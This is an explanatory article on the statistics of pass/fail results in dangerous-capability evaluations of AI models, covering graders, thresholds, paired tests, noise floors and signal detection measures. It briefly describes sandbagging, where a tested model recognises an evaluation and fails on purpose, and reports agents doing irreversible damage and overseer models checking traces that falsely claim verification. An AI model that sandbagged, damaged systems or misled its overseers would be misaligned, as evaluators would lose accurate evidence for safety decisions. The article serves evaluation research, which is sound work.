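# Interpreting binary pass/fail results in dangerous-capability evaluations

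## How a pass or a fail is produced, and what can change it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone to make a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of the method, which is to write a suite of tasks that represent the capabilities someone would need for misuse, then see whether the model can score highly on it. An item is one question or task, and an attempt is one try at it by the tested model. Many evaluations give each attempt a pass or a fail and report a pass rate, the share of attempts or items with a pass. A change in the pass rate can result from a change in the model's capability or from several other causes, and the appropriate response depends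 on the cause.

In a simple cybersecurity evaluation, for example, the tested model receives code with a security flaw. If the model finds and exploits the flaw, it can read a hidden piece of text, and it passes by submitting that text. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example. The format resembles "capture the flag" competitions, in which human teams win points by finding hidden pieces of text called "flags".

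Major AI laboratories share a biology test called the Virology Capabilities Test. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, an organisation that runs this test and similar ones on new models, uses two answer formats across its tests. The model must either select all the correct answers from a list or write a free answer, which a grader compares with a rubric.

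Developers have tied consequences to the results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger security and deployment controls when a model crosses them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers initial access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and it applied the same protections as for an earlier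 model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Developers typically use a low score to argue that a model can't cause the harm and so needs no mitigations, as Shah and colleagues say they do. If the "fail" is wrong, a model that needs mitigations goes without them. A wrong "pass" leads to needless restrictions on a useful model, and Gekker and colleagues add that people may then distrust the evaluation when it finds a real danger.

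### From an answer to a verdict

In the hidden-text task, a model's attempt produces a long record of commands, code and comments. Much of it bears on how capable the model is, such as whether it looked in the right file, whether it recognised the flaw and whether its exploit ran. But the grader is a short program that only compares the submitted text with the correct text. A model that does everything else correctly but miscopies the string gets the same mark as one that never opened the file. The list format in biology is similarly strict, since a model that picks only three of the four correct answers fails.

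Free-text replies need more interpretation, and small choices in the grading program can decide the result. *BioFirewall* (2026), which covers a biosecurity screening system rather than a capability test, documents such a program in unusual detail. The screening model should return a structured verdict of "allow", "flag" or "refuse". If the program finds none, it searches the reply for the words "refuse", "flag" and "allow", in that order, and takes the first match. A reply such as "no reason to refuse, so allow" would therefore count as "refuse". If the reply contains a stock refusal phrase and no opening brace, the program records that the model declined to engage and assigns no verdict.

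When a grader gives a score with more than two possible values, a pass rule has to convert it into a pass or a fail. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests ordinary digital work rather than dangerous capabilities, counts a task as passed when its overall score is at least 85% and no rubric component scores below 3.

After the attempts are marked, someone has to decide which ones count toward the total. In one round of biology tests, SecureBio reported that two comparison models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the items in two datasets, and it compared models on refusal-corrected scores. This correction can change a score considerably. For example, a model that refuses 35 of 100 items and gets 40 right has a pass rate of 40% if refusals count as failures and about 62% if they are excluded. The higher figure assumes that the model would have done equally well on the items it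 refused.

The last step is the verdict. Shah and colleagues map each capability threshold to a specific score on the evaluations. Gekker and colleagues mention other kinds of threshold, such as a number of vulnerabilities found from a given list or performance at high-school level. They also distinguish systems that issue a verdict automatically from those in which experts read the results first.

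### Three deciders

The tested model, the grader and the institution that draws the verdict all make yes-or-no decisions in this chain. Each has a decision threshold, which is how much evidence it requires for a "yes", and a decision rule, which is how it combines the evidence to rank cases from weakest to strongest.

A tested model's threshold for answering or acting at all can change while its knowledge stays the same. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts (standing instructions that precede a user's request). All 13 refused more readily under prompts that prioritized refusing than under prompts that prioritized answering, but their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones changed much less. The experiment measured refusals, not dangerous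 capabilities, but a model that refuses virology questions would score lower through the same mechanism. *Represented but misread* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from other experiments. It finds that the threshold depends on the prompt as well as on the model, so a model's threshold is hard to interpret unless the prompt is known.

Graders decide whether an answer is good enough, and they differ in how much they demand, which can make a bad grader look like a good one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this for automated graders in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They measure how often a grader keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant meaning alone (invariance) and how often it changes its verdict when the meaning does change (sensitivity). Suppose one grader's invariance and sensitivity add up to 1 at every threshold, and a better grader's always add up to slightly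 more. If the worse grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 at its default threshold and the better grader has 0.1 at its own, comparing their sensitivity at the defaults favours the worse grader. Chen and colleagues recommend asking every grader for a graded score and applying the threshold oneself.

The institution decides whether the results together show a capability that its policy requires it to act on, and those results may conflict. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants, which found that AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multi-stage work.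 Two institutions could rank the same two models in opposite orders if one gave most weight to written protocols and the other to completed laboratory work.

A claim that "the threshold shifted" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the threshold belongs to the tested model, the grader, or the institution. If the pass rate on a virology test rises because the model has become more willing to answer, the model knows no more than before, but users can get more information from it, which may well matter for risk. If the pass rate rises because the grader has begun to accept vaguer answers, the model hasn't changed. If the institution lowers its threshold, the verdict can change even when the pass rate stays the same.

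### Threshold shift and rule change

The same definitions serve for all three deciders. Let *x* be a case: a request for the tested model, an answer for the grader, a model with its file of results for the institution. The decider computes a score *s*(*x*) and says "pass" when

*s*(*x*) > *t*,

where *t* is the decision threshold. The function *s* embodies the decision rule. What matters about *s* is the order into which it puts the cases, not the particular numbers.

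A **threshold shift** is a change that preserves this order. The simplest is a new value of *t*. Replacing *s* by *h*(*s*), where *h* is any strictly increasing function, is also a threshold shift, because if *s*(*x*) is larger than *s*(*y*), then *h*(*s*(*x*)) is larger than *h*(*s*(*y*)). As long as *t* lies in the range of *h*, *h*(*s*(*x*)) > *t* holds exactly when *s*(*x*) > *h*⁻¹(*t*), so rescaling the scores has the same effect on the marks as changing the threshold from *t* to *h*⁻¹(*t*). After a pure threshold shift, one set of passes contains the other, so a more lenient grader keeps every old pass and adds some.

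A **rule change** replaces *s* by a score that is not a strictly increasing function of the old one, so that some cases trade places. (Strictly, the order also changes if two tied cases come apart, or if two separate cases become tied. Ties on a large scale are a problem of their own, which comes up below.)

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give a more detailed model of what happens inside such a score. They study language models that grade research proposals, and write the score as

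*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w*·*z*(*x*) + *b*).

Here *z*(*x*) lists the grader's assessments of *x* on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights *w* set how much each criterion counts, *b* is an overall offset, and *g* is a strictly increasing function that turns the total into the reported number. Changing only *b* shifts every total by the same amount, so the order of the cases stays the same. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also preserves the order. If the weights change relative to one another, some pairs of cases switch order, provided the cases are varied enough.

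Suppose a grader scores answers to a virology question on diagnosis and completeness, each out of ten. Answer A gets 8 and 2, and answer B gets 3 and 7. If the grader counts diagnosis double, A gets 18 points and B gets 13, so with a cutoff of 15, A passes and B fails. If a new grader counts completeness double instead, A gets 12 and B gets 17. No cutoff can then restore the original results, because any cutoff low enough to pass A also passes B.

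The pass rule of *EverydayBench* contains both kinds of parameter. Moving the overall cutoff from 85% to 80% is a threshold shift, which adds passes and removes none. Raising the minimum for each component from 3 to 4 changes the rule, although it looks like the same sort of adjustment. Before that change, a task with an excellent overall score and one component at 3 ranked above a mediocre task with every component at 4. After it, the first task ranks below the second.

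A single intervention can change both the threshold and how well the decider separates cases. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifts only the threshold in three models answering factual questions. Changing the temperature moved the threshold and also changed how well the models separated correct from incorrect answers.

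### Why two pass rates cannot tell them apart

Suppose an evaluation of 20 items gives a pass rate of 40% in spring and 55% in autumn, that is, 8 passes and then 11. Under a threshold shift, the same 8 items pass again and 3 more join them. Under a rule change, perhaps only 3 of the old 8 still pass and 8 different items have come in. The two sets of passes need not even overlap, since 8 and 11 make only 19. All of these histories produce the same two percentages. A pass rate counts the passes and drops the information about which items they were, so no amount of care with the two percentages will recover it. (Comparing the marks item by item recovers some of it.)

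An unchanged rate can also be ambiguous, because models that behave differently can get the same score. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, reached almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a benchmark of when to use a tool. One model rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Signal detection theory separates how well a decider distinguishes the cases (d′) from where its threshold lies (c), but estimating these requires two rates instead of one.

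Economists face the same difficulty when doctors diagnose similar patients at different rates. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) argue that such doctors may differ in skill as well as in preferences, which are roughly how strong the evidence must be before each doctor makes the diagnosis. Standard approaches attribute the differences entirely to preferences. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu could separate skill from preferences only partly, and only where patients were assigned to doctors almost at random.

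The difference may also be due to chance. If the two sets of 20 marks are independent, the standard error of the difference between 40% and 55% is about 16 percentage points, so a 15-point gap would be ordinary even if nothing had changed. With 200 items, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and chance becomes a poor explanation for the same gap.

The other possibility is resolution loss, in which nearly every case gets the same score. In Zhang and Yang's model, this happens when *g* is almost flat. The grader may still list specific defects in each proposal, but its scores hardly vary. With a fixed cutoff, resolution loss pushes the pass rate close to 0% or 100%, so it would be an unlikely explanation for a 55% pass rate. It is easier to miss when the procedure always accepts a fixed share of cases, such as the top 30%, because the pass rate stays at 30% even though which cases pass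 depends on how ties are broken.

The distinction matters because each problem needs a different response. Recalibration can correct a threshold shift. If a new grader gives every answer ten points more than the old one, moving the cut up by ten points restores the old marks. This requires graded scores or a fixed set of cases that both graders have scored; the two pass rates are not enough. Recalibration fails after a rule change, as answers A and B showed. The evaluator then has to rescore the old and new answers with the same grader so that both rates come from one rule. When a score has lost its resolution, Zhang and Yang recommend withholding the grader rather than recalibrating or rescoring, because its scores no longer have any order to recalibrate.

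## What paired pass/fail marks can show by themselves

A pass rate from a handful of attempts is a rough estimate, so the first thing to check about a change is whether luck alone could explain it. Suppose a model passes a task in 3 of 10 independent attempts, each with the same true chance of success. The exact 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true chance were below 7%, the model would pass three or more times less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above 65%, three or fewer passes would be equally rare.

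More attempts narrow the interval slowly. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of AI agents that damage things while working, reports that the most capable model it tested did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. The exact interval still runs from 5.3% to 32.8%. At the observed rate, an auditor who ran the task once would miss the damage 84% of the time.

Two results from a cyber range (a simulated network that models try to break into) were 3 passes in 10 attempts and 6 in 10. The second pass rate is double the first, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. If the 20 attempts, 9 of them passes, were split at random into two sets of ten, the passes would be divided at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* ≈ 0.37). An evaluator would need more than 40 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference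 between pass rates of 30% and 60%.

The same result also isn't evidence that the two rates are equal. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 72. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers studies of how much AI helps people to cause harm, recommends equivalence testing when a result isn't significant. The evaluator specifies beforehand the largest difference that wouldn't matter for policy, then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The paper also recommends samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of safety concern, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm.

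### When the model never passes

A model that fails all 10 attempts may still have a substantial chance of passing. If its true pass rate is *p*, the chance of 10 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* reaches about 26%. So 0 passes in 10 attempts is consistent with a true pass rate of up to about 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence. For *n* attempts with no passes, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

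Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn this into a test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold *p*₀ and concludes that the true rate is lower only if so few passes would be improbable at *p*₀. "Absent" therefore means "rarer than *p*₀", and the required number of attempts depends heavily on *p*₀. With a 5% chance of wrongly declaring absence, the exact binomial calculation gives these sample sizes:

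| Rate to rule out (*p*₀) | Attempts, if none may pass | Attempts, if one may pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These are minimum sizes, and a safe model can still fail the test. A model with a true pass rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of passing at least once in 299 attempts, and under the no-passes rule a single pass means the evaluator can't rule out a rate of 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, in which the evaluator updates the evidence after each attempt and stops once it is strong enough to conclude that the capability is present or absent. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. Testing several capabilities requires more attempts for each one. To keep the chance of any false "absent" at 5% across five capabilities, the simplest correction allows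 each test only a 1% chance, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes 459 attempts without a pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability as absent had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same 299 trials for a rate of 1%, though for harmful outputs rather than capabilities, and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with formalising the underlying bound. Kaur also considers the harder question of how far a clean result should move someone unsure whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%. It takes 138 clean trials to shift the odds by a factor of two and 458 to shift them by a factor of ten. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean trials, the size of the red-teaming benchmark AdvBench, provide barely any evidence, multiplying the odds of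 the higher rate by only 0.77.

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that trials are roughly independent and draw on the model's real ability. Three hundred attempts at one task provide little evidence about other tasks. And a model that recognises the test and deliberately fails (sandbagging) can produce 300 failures from a single decision, so the extra trials add almost no evidence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a template for arguing that a system is too weak to be dangerous. Besides giving test scores, the developer must explain why the evaluation was sufficient, for example with evidence that it guarded against sandbagging and against prompts or tools that failed to bring out the model's full ability. The institute adds that confidence in such an argument should fall as scores approach the capability threshold.

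### The same items, before and after

When both conditions use the same items, the evaluator can cross-tabulate the marks instead of comparing two totals. Here are two invented evaluations of 100 items, in both of which the pass rate rises from 40% to 55%:

| Before → after | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass → pass | 40 | 20 |
| Fail → pass | 15 | 35 |
| Pass → fail | 0 | 20 |
| Fail → fail | 45 | 25 |

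McNemar's test is the standard test for such data. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it because the same 164 programming problems appear in every condition of its experiment, so the marks come in pairs rather than as independent samples. If *b* items went from pass to fail and *c* went from fail to pass, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Items with the same mark both times don't affect the statistic. If nothing had changed, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is 15²/15 = 15 for Table A and 15²/55 ≈ 4.1 for Table B. Table A is strong evidence of a net rise, while Table B is borderline, with *p* ≈ 0.04 from this formula and about 0.06 from an exact calculation on the 55 flips. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar disagreement for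 one of seven closely matched pairs of models. The formula gave *p* = 0.049 and the exact test 0.054, so the difference was significant at the 0.05 level only by the formula.

Pairing can also reveal a difference that the totals leave in doubt. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains McNemar's test with an example of 20 items. A new method fixes 8 old failures and breaks 1 old success, and the exact paired test gives *p* ≈ 0.04. Fisher's test on the totals, 8 of 20 against 15 of 20, gives about 0.05 because it doesn't use the fact that 11 items had the same result both times.

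However, McNemar's test detects only a net change. If 35 items had flipped in each direction, the statistic would be zero even though 70 of the 100 marks had changed. To tell a threshold shift from a rule change, the evaluator has to look at the smaller of the two flip counts, which is 0 in Table A and 20 in Table B.

Without noise, a threshold shift can flip items in only one direction, because one set of passes contains the other. Table B has flips in both directions, so a threshold shift alone cannot explain it, and the relative order of some items must have changed.

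Table A is consistent with a threshold shift but doesn't prove one. The decision rule may have reordered the 40 items that passed both times, or the 45 that failed both times, and pass/fail marks would not show this. A model that had learned to solve 15 more items would also produce Table A. If two graders marked the same stored answers, the flips come from differences between the graders. If the model answered again before the second marking, the answers changed too, and the table mixes changes in the answers with changes in the grading.

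### How many items flip when nothing has changed

The main objection to reading Table B as a rule change is that real evaluations are noisy. If a model passes an item with probability *p*, two identical runs disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is 50% for an item the model passes half the time, and still 18% for one it passes 90% of the time.

Noise could account for all of Table B. Suppose every item had a 40% chance of passing before and a 55% chance after, with no differences between items. The expected counts would be 22 pass/pass, 33 fail-to-pass, 18 pass-to-fail and 27 fail/fail, which is close to the table. The table alone therefore can't rule out that every item became easier by the same amount and that the 20 pass-to-fail flips were bad luck the second time.

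The retest floor can help here. It is the amount of disagreement between two runs when nothing has changed, and the evaluator measures it by repeating the old condition exactly and cross-tabulating the results in the same way. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gave 12 models the same 73 simulated aircraft emergencies three times each, and 30.6% of the model–task pairs had both passes and failures. In each of those cases, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so two runs differed on about 20% of the marks on average. On 100 items, that would be about 10 flips each way. If Table B came from an evaluation with this floor, its 20 reverse flips would be about twice what reruns produce, and a rule change would be a serious possible explanation. Table A would also look unusual, since a few unstable items should fail by chance even after a pure threshold shift.

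But the floor varies far too much to borrow from another evaluation, or even from another model. Two of the models in *AeroCopilotBench* had nearly equal success rates, 58.9% and 59.4%, but one passed 50.7% of the tasks all three times and the other only 42.5%. At the other extreme, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 function-calling tasks ten times on three models, with the temperature set to zero. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks ever changed their mark. With a floor that low, 20 reverse flips in 100 items would be very hard to put down to chance. (Neither benchmark tests dangerous capabilities.)

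An exact rerun can also set the floor too low. Chen, Qian and colleagues made harmless changes to their prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%, but the tasks it passed changed. The spread of the differences implies that up to about 4% of the marks differed between two wordings. So if the prompt template changed between the spring and autumn tests, some two-way flips may come from the wording, even though the grader's decision rule stayed the same. The floor should account for every incidental change between the two conditions.

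The floor is an estimate, and a small rerun may give a poor one. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how often the results of Sonnet, an Anthropic model, varied under one configuration. Results varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one campaign and on 46% of 50 of those tasks in another. At the first campaign's rate, a random draw of 50 would include about 13 varying tasks, but the second campaign found 23. A single pass can also mean little. Over five runs per task, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

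### Estimating each item's pass probability

With repeated attempts, each item's mark can be replaced by an estimate of its pass probability. The argument about one-way flips then extends to noisy scores. If random variation of a constant size affects the score before the cut is applied, lowering the cut raises each item's pass probability or leaves it unchanged. A rule change can raise some items' probabilities and lower others. A drop from 10 passes in 10 attempts to 1 in 10 is therefore informative in a way that a single flip isn't, because chance would produce a gap that large about once in 10,000 comparisons.

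In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied this idea to new versions of small language models, testing each version ten times on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about physics, law, psychology and economics. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but Cacioli classed 11.0% of the questions as reliably improved and 10.3% as reliably worse. Single runs were a poor guide to which questions had changed. Of the 329 questions whose mark differed between single runs of the two versions, 83 showed no reliable change over ten attempts, and 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions got the same mark in both single runs.

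The percentages call for some caution because the study's formula counts a change of two passes in ten as reliable for the Llama pair, yet an item whose pass probability stays at 50% will show a gap of at least two passes in about half of all comparisons. The paper's counts of changed questions are also inconsistent, with 426 in one place and a total of 591 in another. Shuffling the version labels gives better evidence because it shows how many changes would appear if the versions were interchangeable. For Llama, the numbers of improvements and deteriorations both exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffles. For the other pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, only the improvements did, and narrowly.

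Cacioli also found that questions the old model nearly always failed tended to improve, while those it nearly always passed tended to get worse. More randomness would produce the same pattern, because it pulls every probability towards the middle. Items can therefore move in both directions without a rule change, so the evaluator should check which ones got worse. The results by subject are harder to explain this way. Llama got worse at physics and better at the other three subjects, whereas Qwen got worse at law and better at the other three.

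Ten attempts per item may be more than an evaluator can afford, since a single attempt at a long task can cost hundreds of dollars. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present the UK AI Security Institute's method for getting more out of few attempts. HiBayES is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which means that it estimates the items together and lets each estimate draw on the others. In the version for tasks that a model tends to pass always or never, item *i* has its own pass probability *θᵢ*, and the number of passes *kᵢ* in *nᵢ* attempts follows

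*kᵢ* ~ Binomial(*nᵢ*, *θᵢ*), with *θᵢ* ~ Beta(*pφ*, (1 − *p*)*φ*).

*p* is the average pass probability for items of that kind, and *φ* measures how similar their pass probabilities are. When *φ* is large, every item's pass probability is near *p*, and when it is small, most are close to 0 or 1. For given values of *p* and *φ*, the best estimate for an item is (*pφ* + *kᵢ*) / (*φ* + *nᵢ*), a weighted average of the item's own pass rate and *p*.

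If a model passes an item 3 times out of 3 in a suite where the average is 40%, the raw estimate is 100%. With *φ* = 5, the pooled estimate is (2 + 3)/(5 + 3), or about 63%. With *φ* = 0.5, it is about 91%, because three passes are much stronger evidence of a high pass rate in a suite where most items are all-or-nothing. The method estimates *φ* and its uncertainty from the data. The full model also lets *p* depend on the tested model, the difficulty of the task and how much reasoning the model may do.

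Luettgau and colleagues tried this on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general-purpose AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. Most tasks had a success rate near 0 or 1, and the model above fitted the results better than one without the Beta distribution. *HoF-Bench* (2026) is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation because it tests whether AI systems can rediscover real security flaws. It also found that repeated runs resemble one another more than ordinary binomial sampling allows. All-or-nothing items rarely flip by chance, so two-way flips among them are more informative. But repeated attempts at the same items provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty on a mathematics test and a tool-use test, although the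 ranking of the models hardly changed.

Pooling helps only if the items in a group are similar enough to share a distribution. If one item in a virology suite differs from the rest, the statistical model will pull that item's estimate towards an average that doesn't apply to it, which could hide the one dangerous thing that the tested model does reliably. The attempts must also be independent once the item's difficulty is taken into account, and with few data the choice of prior distributions affects the answer. Pooling also can't make up for having only one attempt per item from one model. A pass is equally likely whether every item has a 40% chance of passing or 40% of items always pass, so these data contain no information about *φ*. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses a similar model of benchmarks and recommends several attempts per item because a score based on one attempt each has a large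 variance.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the interval for one model's performance lies wholly inside the wider interval for the other's. This rule is risky for safety claims because it could declare two models equivalent just because the evaluator had barely tested one of them. With very few attempts, a model's interval could run from 10% to 90%, which would contain almost any other model's interval. An equivalence test with limits set in advance avoids this problem.

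A simpler alternative is the hierarchical bootstrap in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026). The evaluator repeatedly resamples the tasks, then the attempts within each task, and recalculates the pass rate each time to see how much it varies. This method needs no prior distributions, but it may be less stable when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with a related method, the cluster bootstrap. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

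An evaluator can extend a hierarchical model to compare results before and after a change by including a shift shared by all items and each item's deviation from that shift. If the noise follows a logistic curve of constant width, moving the cut changes every item's log-odds of passing, log(*θᵢ*/(1 − *θᵢ*)), by the same amount, so the deviations should be close to zero. Large deviations would suggest a rule change, provided they are larger than the deviations between two runs of the unchanged evaluation.

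## Separating the threshold from discriminability

A table of flips shows which marks changed, but not whether the new marks are better. If the evaluator knows which answers are actually adequate, for example from expert review, they can also calculate the hit rate *H*, which is the share of adequate answers that the grader passes, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of inadequate answers that it passes. The evaluator can then use signal detection theory to calculate d′ (discriminability) and c (the position of the threshold) from these two rates.

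Suppose experts have judged 1,000 free-text answers to virology questions and found 400 adequate and 600 inadequate. An automated grader passes 400 of the answers, and after an update it passes 546. Here are two ways in which it could have reached the second number:

| | Adequate answers passed | Inadequate answers passed | *H* | *F* | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 280 | 120 | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
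| After, history A | 336 | 210 | 84% | 35% | 1.38 | −0.30 |
| After, history B | 372 | 174 | 93% | 29% | 2.03 | −0.46 |

The pass rate is 54.6% in both histories. In history A, the grader has become more lenient towards good and bad answers alike, and its share of correct marks has fallen from 76% to 73%. In history B, the grader has become better at telling good answers from bad ones, and 80% of its marks are correct.

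### How the two measures work

The standard version of the theory assumes that the grader's scores for inadequate answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores for adequate answers follow the same distribution, shifted up by d′. The grader passes every answer that scores above a threshold *t*. If Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, then

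*F* = Φ(−*t*) and *H* = Φ(d′ − *t*).

Let z be the inverse of Φ, which converts a rate back into a number of standard deviations. Then z(*F*) = −*t* and z(*H*) = d′ − *t*, and subtracting one from the other gives

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*).

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the two means to the threshold, *t* − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

Before the update, z(*H*) is 0.524 and z(*F*) is −0.842, so d′ is 1.37 and c is 0.16. A positive c means the grader is strict, a negative c means it is lenient, and a c of zero means it makes both kinds of error at the same rate.

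Eliminating *t* from the two equations gives *H* = Φ(d′ + z(*F*)). This is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, which shows every pair of rates that the grader could produce by moving its threshold. With d′ at 1.37, a threshold strict enough to pass only 5% of inadequate answers would pass 39% of adequate ones, and a threshold that passes half of the inadequate answers would pass 91% of the adequate ones. History A lies almost exactly on the old curve. History B lies well above it, and no threshold could have taken the old grader there. (The area under the curve is a measure of ranking, since it equals the chance that a random adequate answer outscores a random inadequate one.)

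Both measures have sampling error. Treating the two sets of marks as independent gives a standard error for the change in d′ of about 0.13 for history A and 0.14 for history B. History B's gain of 0.66 is therefore much larger than sampling error would likely produce. History A's change of 0.01 is compatible with a true change of up to a quarter of a unit in either direction. With 50 answers instead of 1,000, in the same proportions, the standard errors would be about 0.6, and the evaluator couldn't tell the two histories apart.

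The formulas also can't be used when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" decisions and 1 to the number of cases in each class. Ten passes out of ten become 10.5/11, or 95.5%. The correction makes d′ finite, but its value then depends on the number of cases. A grader that correctly marks 10 adequate and 10 inadequate answers gets a d′ of 3.38, while one that correctly marks 1,000 of each gets 6.58.

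### System prompts and refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth used these measures in their experiment on refusals. Each system prompt prioritized one of eight aims, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. They wrote each aim at three levels of clarity, from vague wording to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases, and worded each combination in three ways, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under these prompts. Refusal was the "yes" decision, so a hit was a refusal of an unsafe request, and a lower c meant more refusals.

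The average threshold for refusing, c, was 0.55 under prompts that prioritized answering and 0.30 under prompts that prioritized refusing. With discriminability, d′, at 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals from about 74% to 82% of unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% of safe ones. The average d′ also differed between some prompts (2.46 for answering, 2.25 for relying on evidence), but which prompt produced the higher d′ varied from model to model.

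Gupta and Tanwisuth measured effect sizes with partial η², the share of variance a factor explains after setting aside the variance due to other factors. The aim of the prompt had a partial η² of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. Clarity had a partial η² of 0.188 for c and 0.014 for d′, and the effect on d′ was not statistically significant. Differences between models had far larger effects, with a partial η² over 0.9 for both measures.

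The results are much less informative about the frontier models. To limit costs, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each. Their estimated d′ values were 3.14, 2.88 and 4.08, and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B got 3.02 on the full set, but these numbers don't support a ranking. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were unsafe, so one changed refusal moves the hit rate under one prompt by 12.5 percentage points. When they repeated the analysis on those 28 requests, the aim of the prompt still mattered more for c (0.215) than for d′ (0.060).

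The definition of a refusal is another weak point. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled each response without seeing the request. One human rater agreed with the final automated labels on 72 of 105 frontier-model responses, and most of the disagreements involved "safe help", in which a model declines but offers a harmless alternative. The analysis counted safe help as a non-refusal. A prompt that encourages alternatives could therefore raise c and make the model look more compliant even if it withheld as much as before.

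### When graders catch nearly every error

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to language models that check another model's work. It tested whether these overseers become gullible when the work comes with a long account of the steps behind it, called a procedural trace. Five overseers judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In each task, one recommendation met all of the user's requirements and another violated exactly one. The overseers could always see a customer review that revealed the violation. The trace ranged from none to an eight-step account that falsely claimed to have verified the violated requirement.

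The overseers didn't become gullible. They caught almost every flawed recommendation at every level of detail, but three of them rejected many more correct ones. Rejection was the "yes" decision here, so those rejections are false alarms. When the reviews carried no label to show which restaurant they described, the pooled results changed as follows:

| Trace | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
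|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 0.75 | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false verification | 0.70 | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

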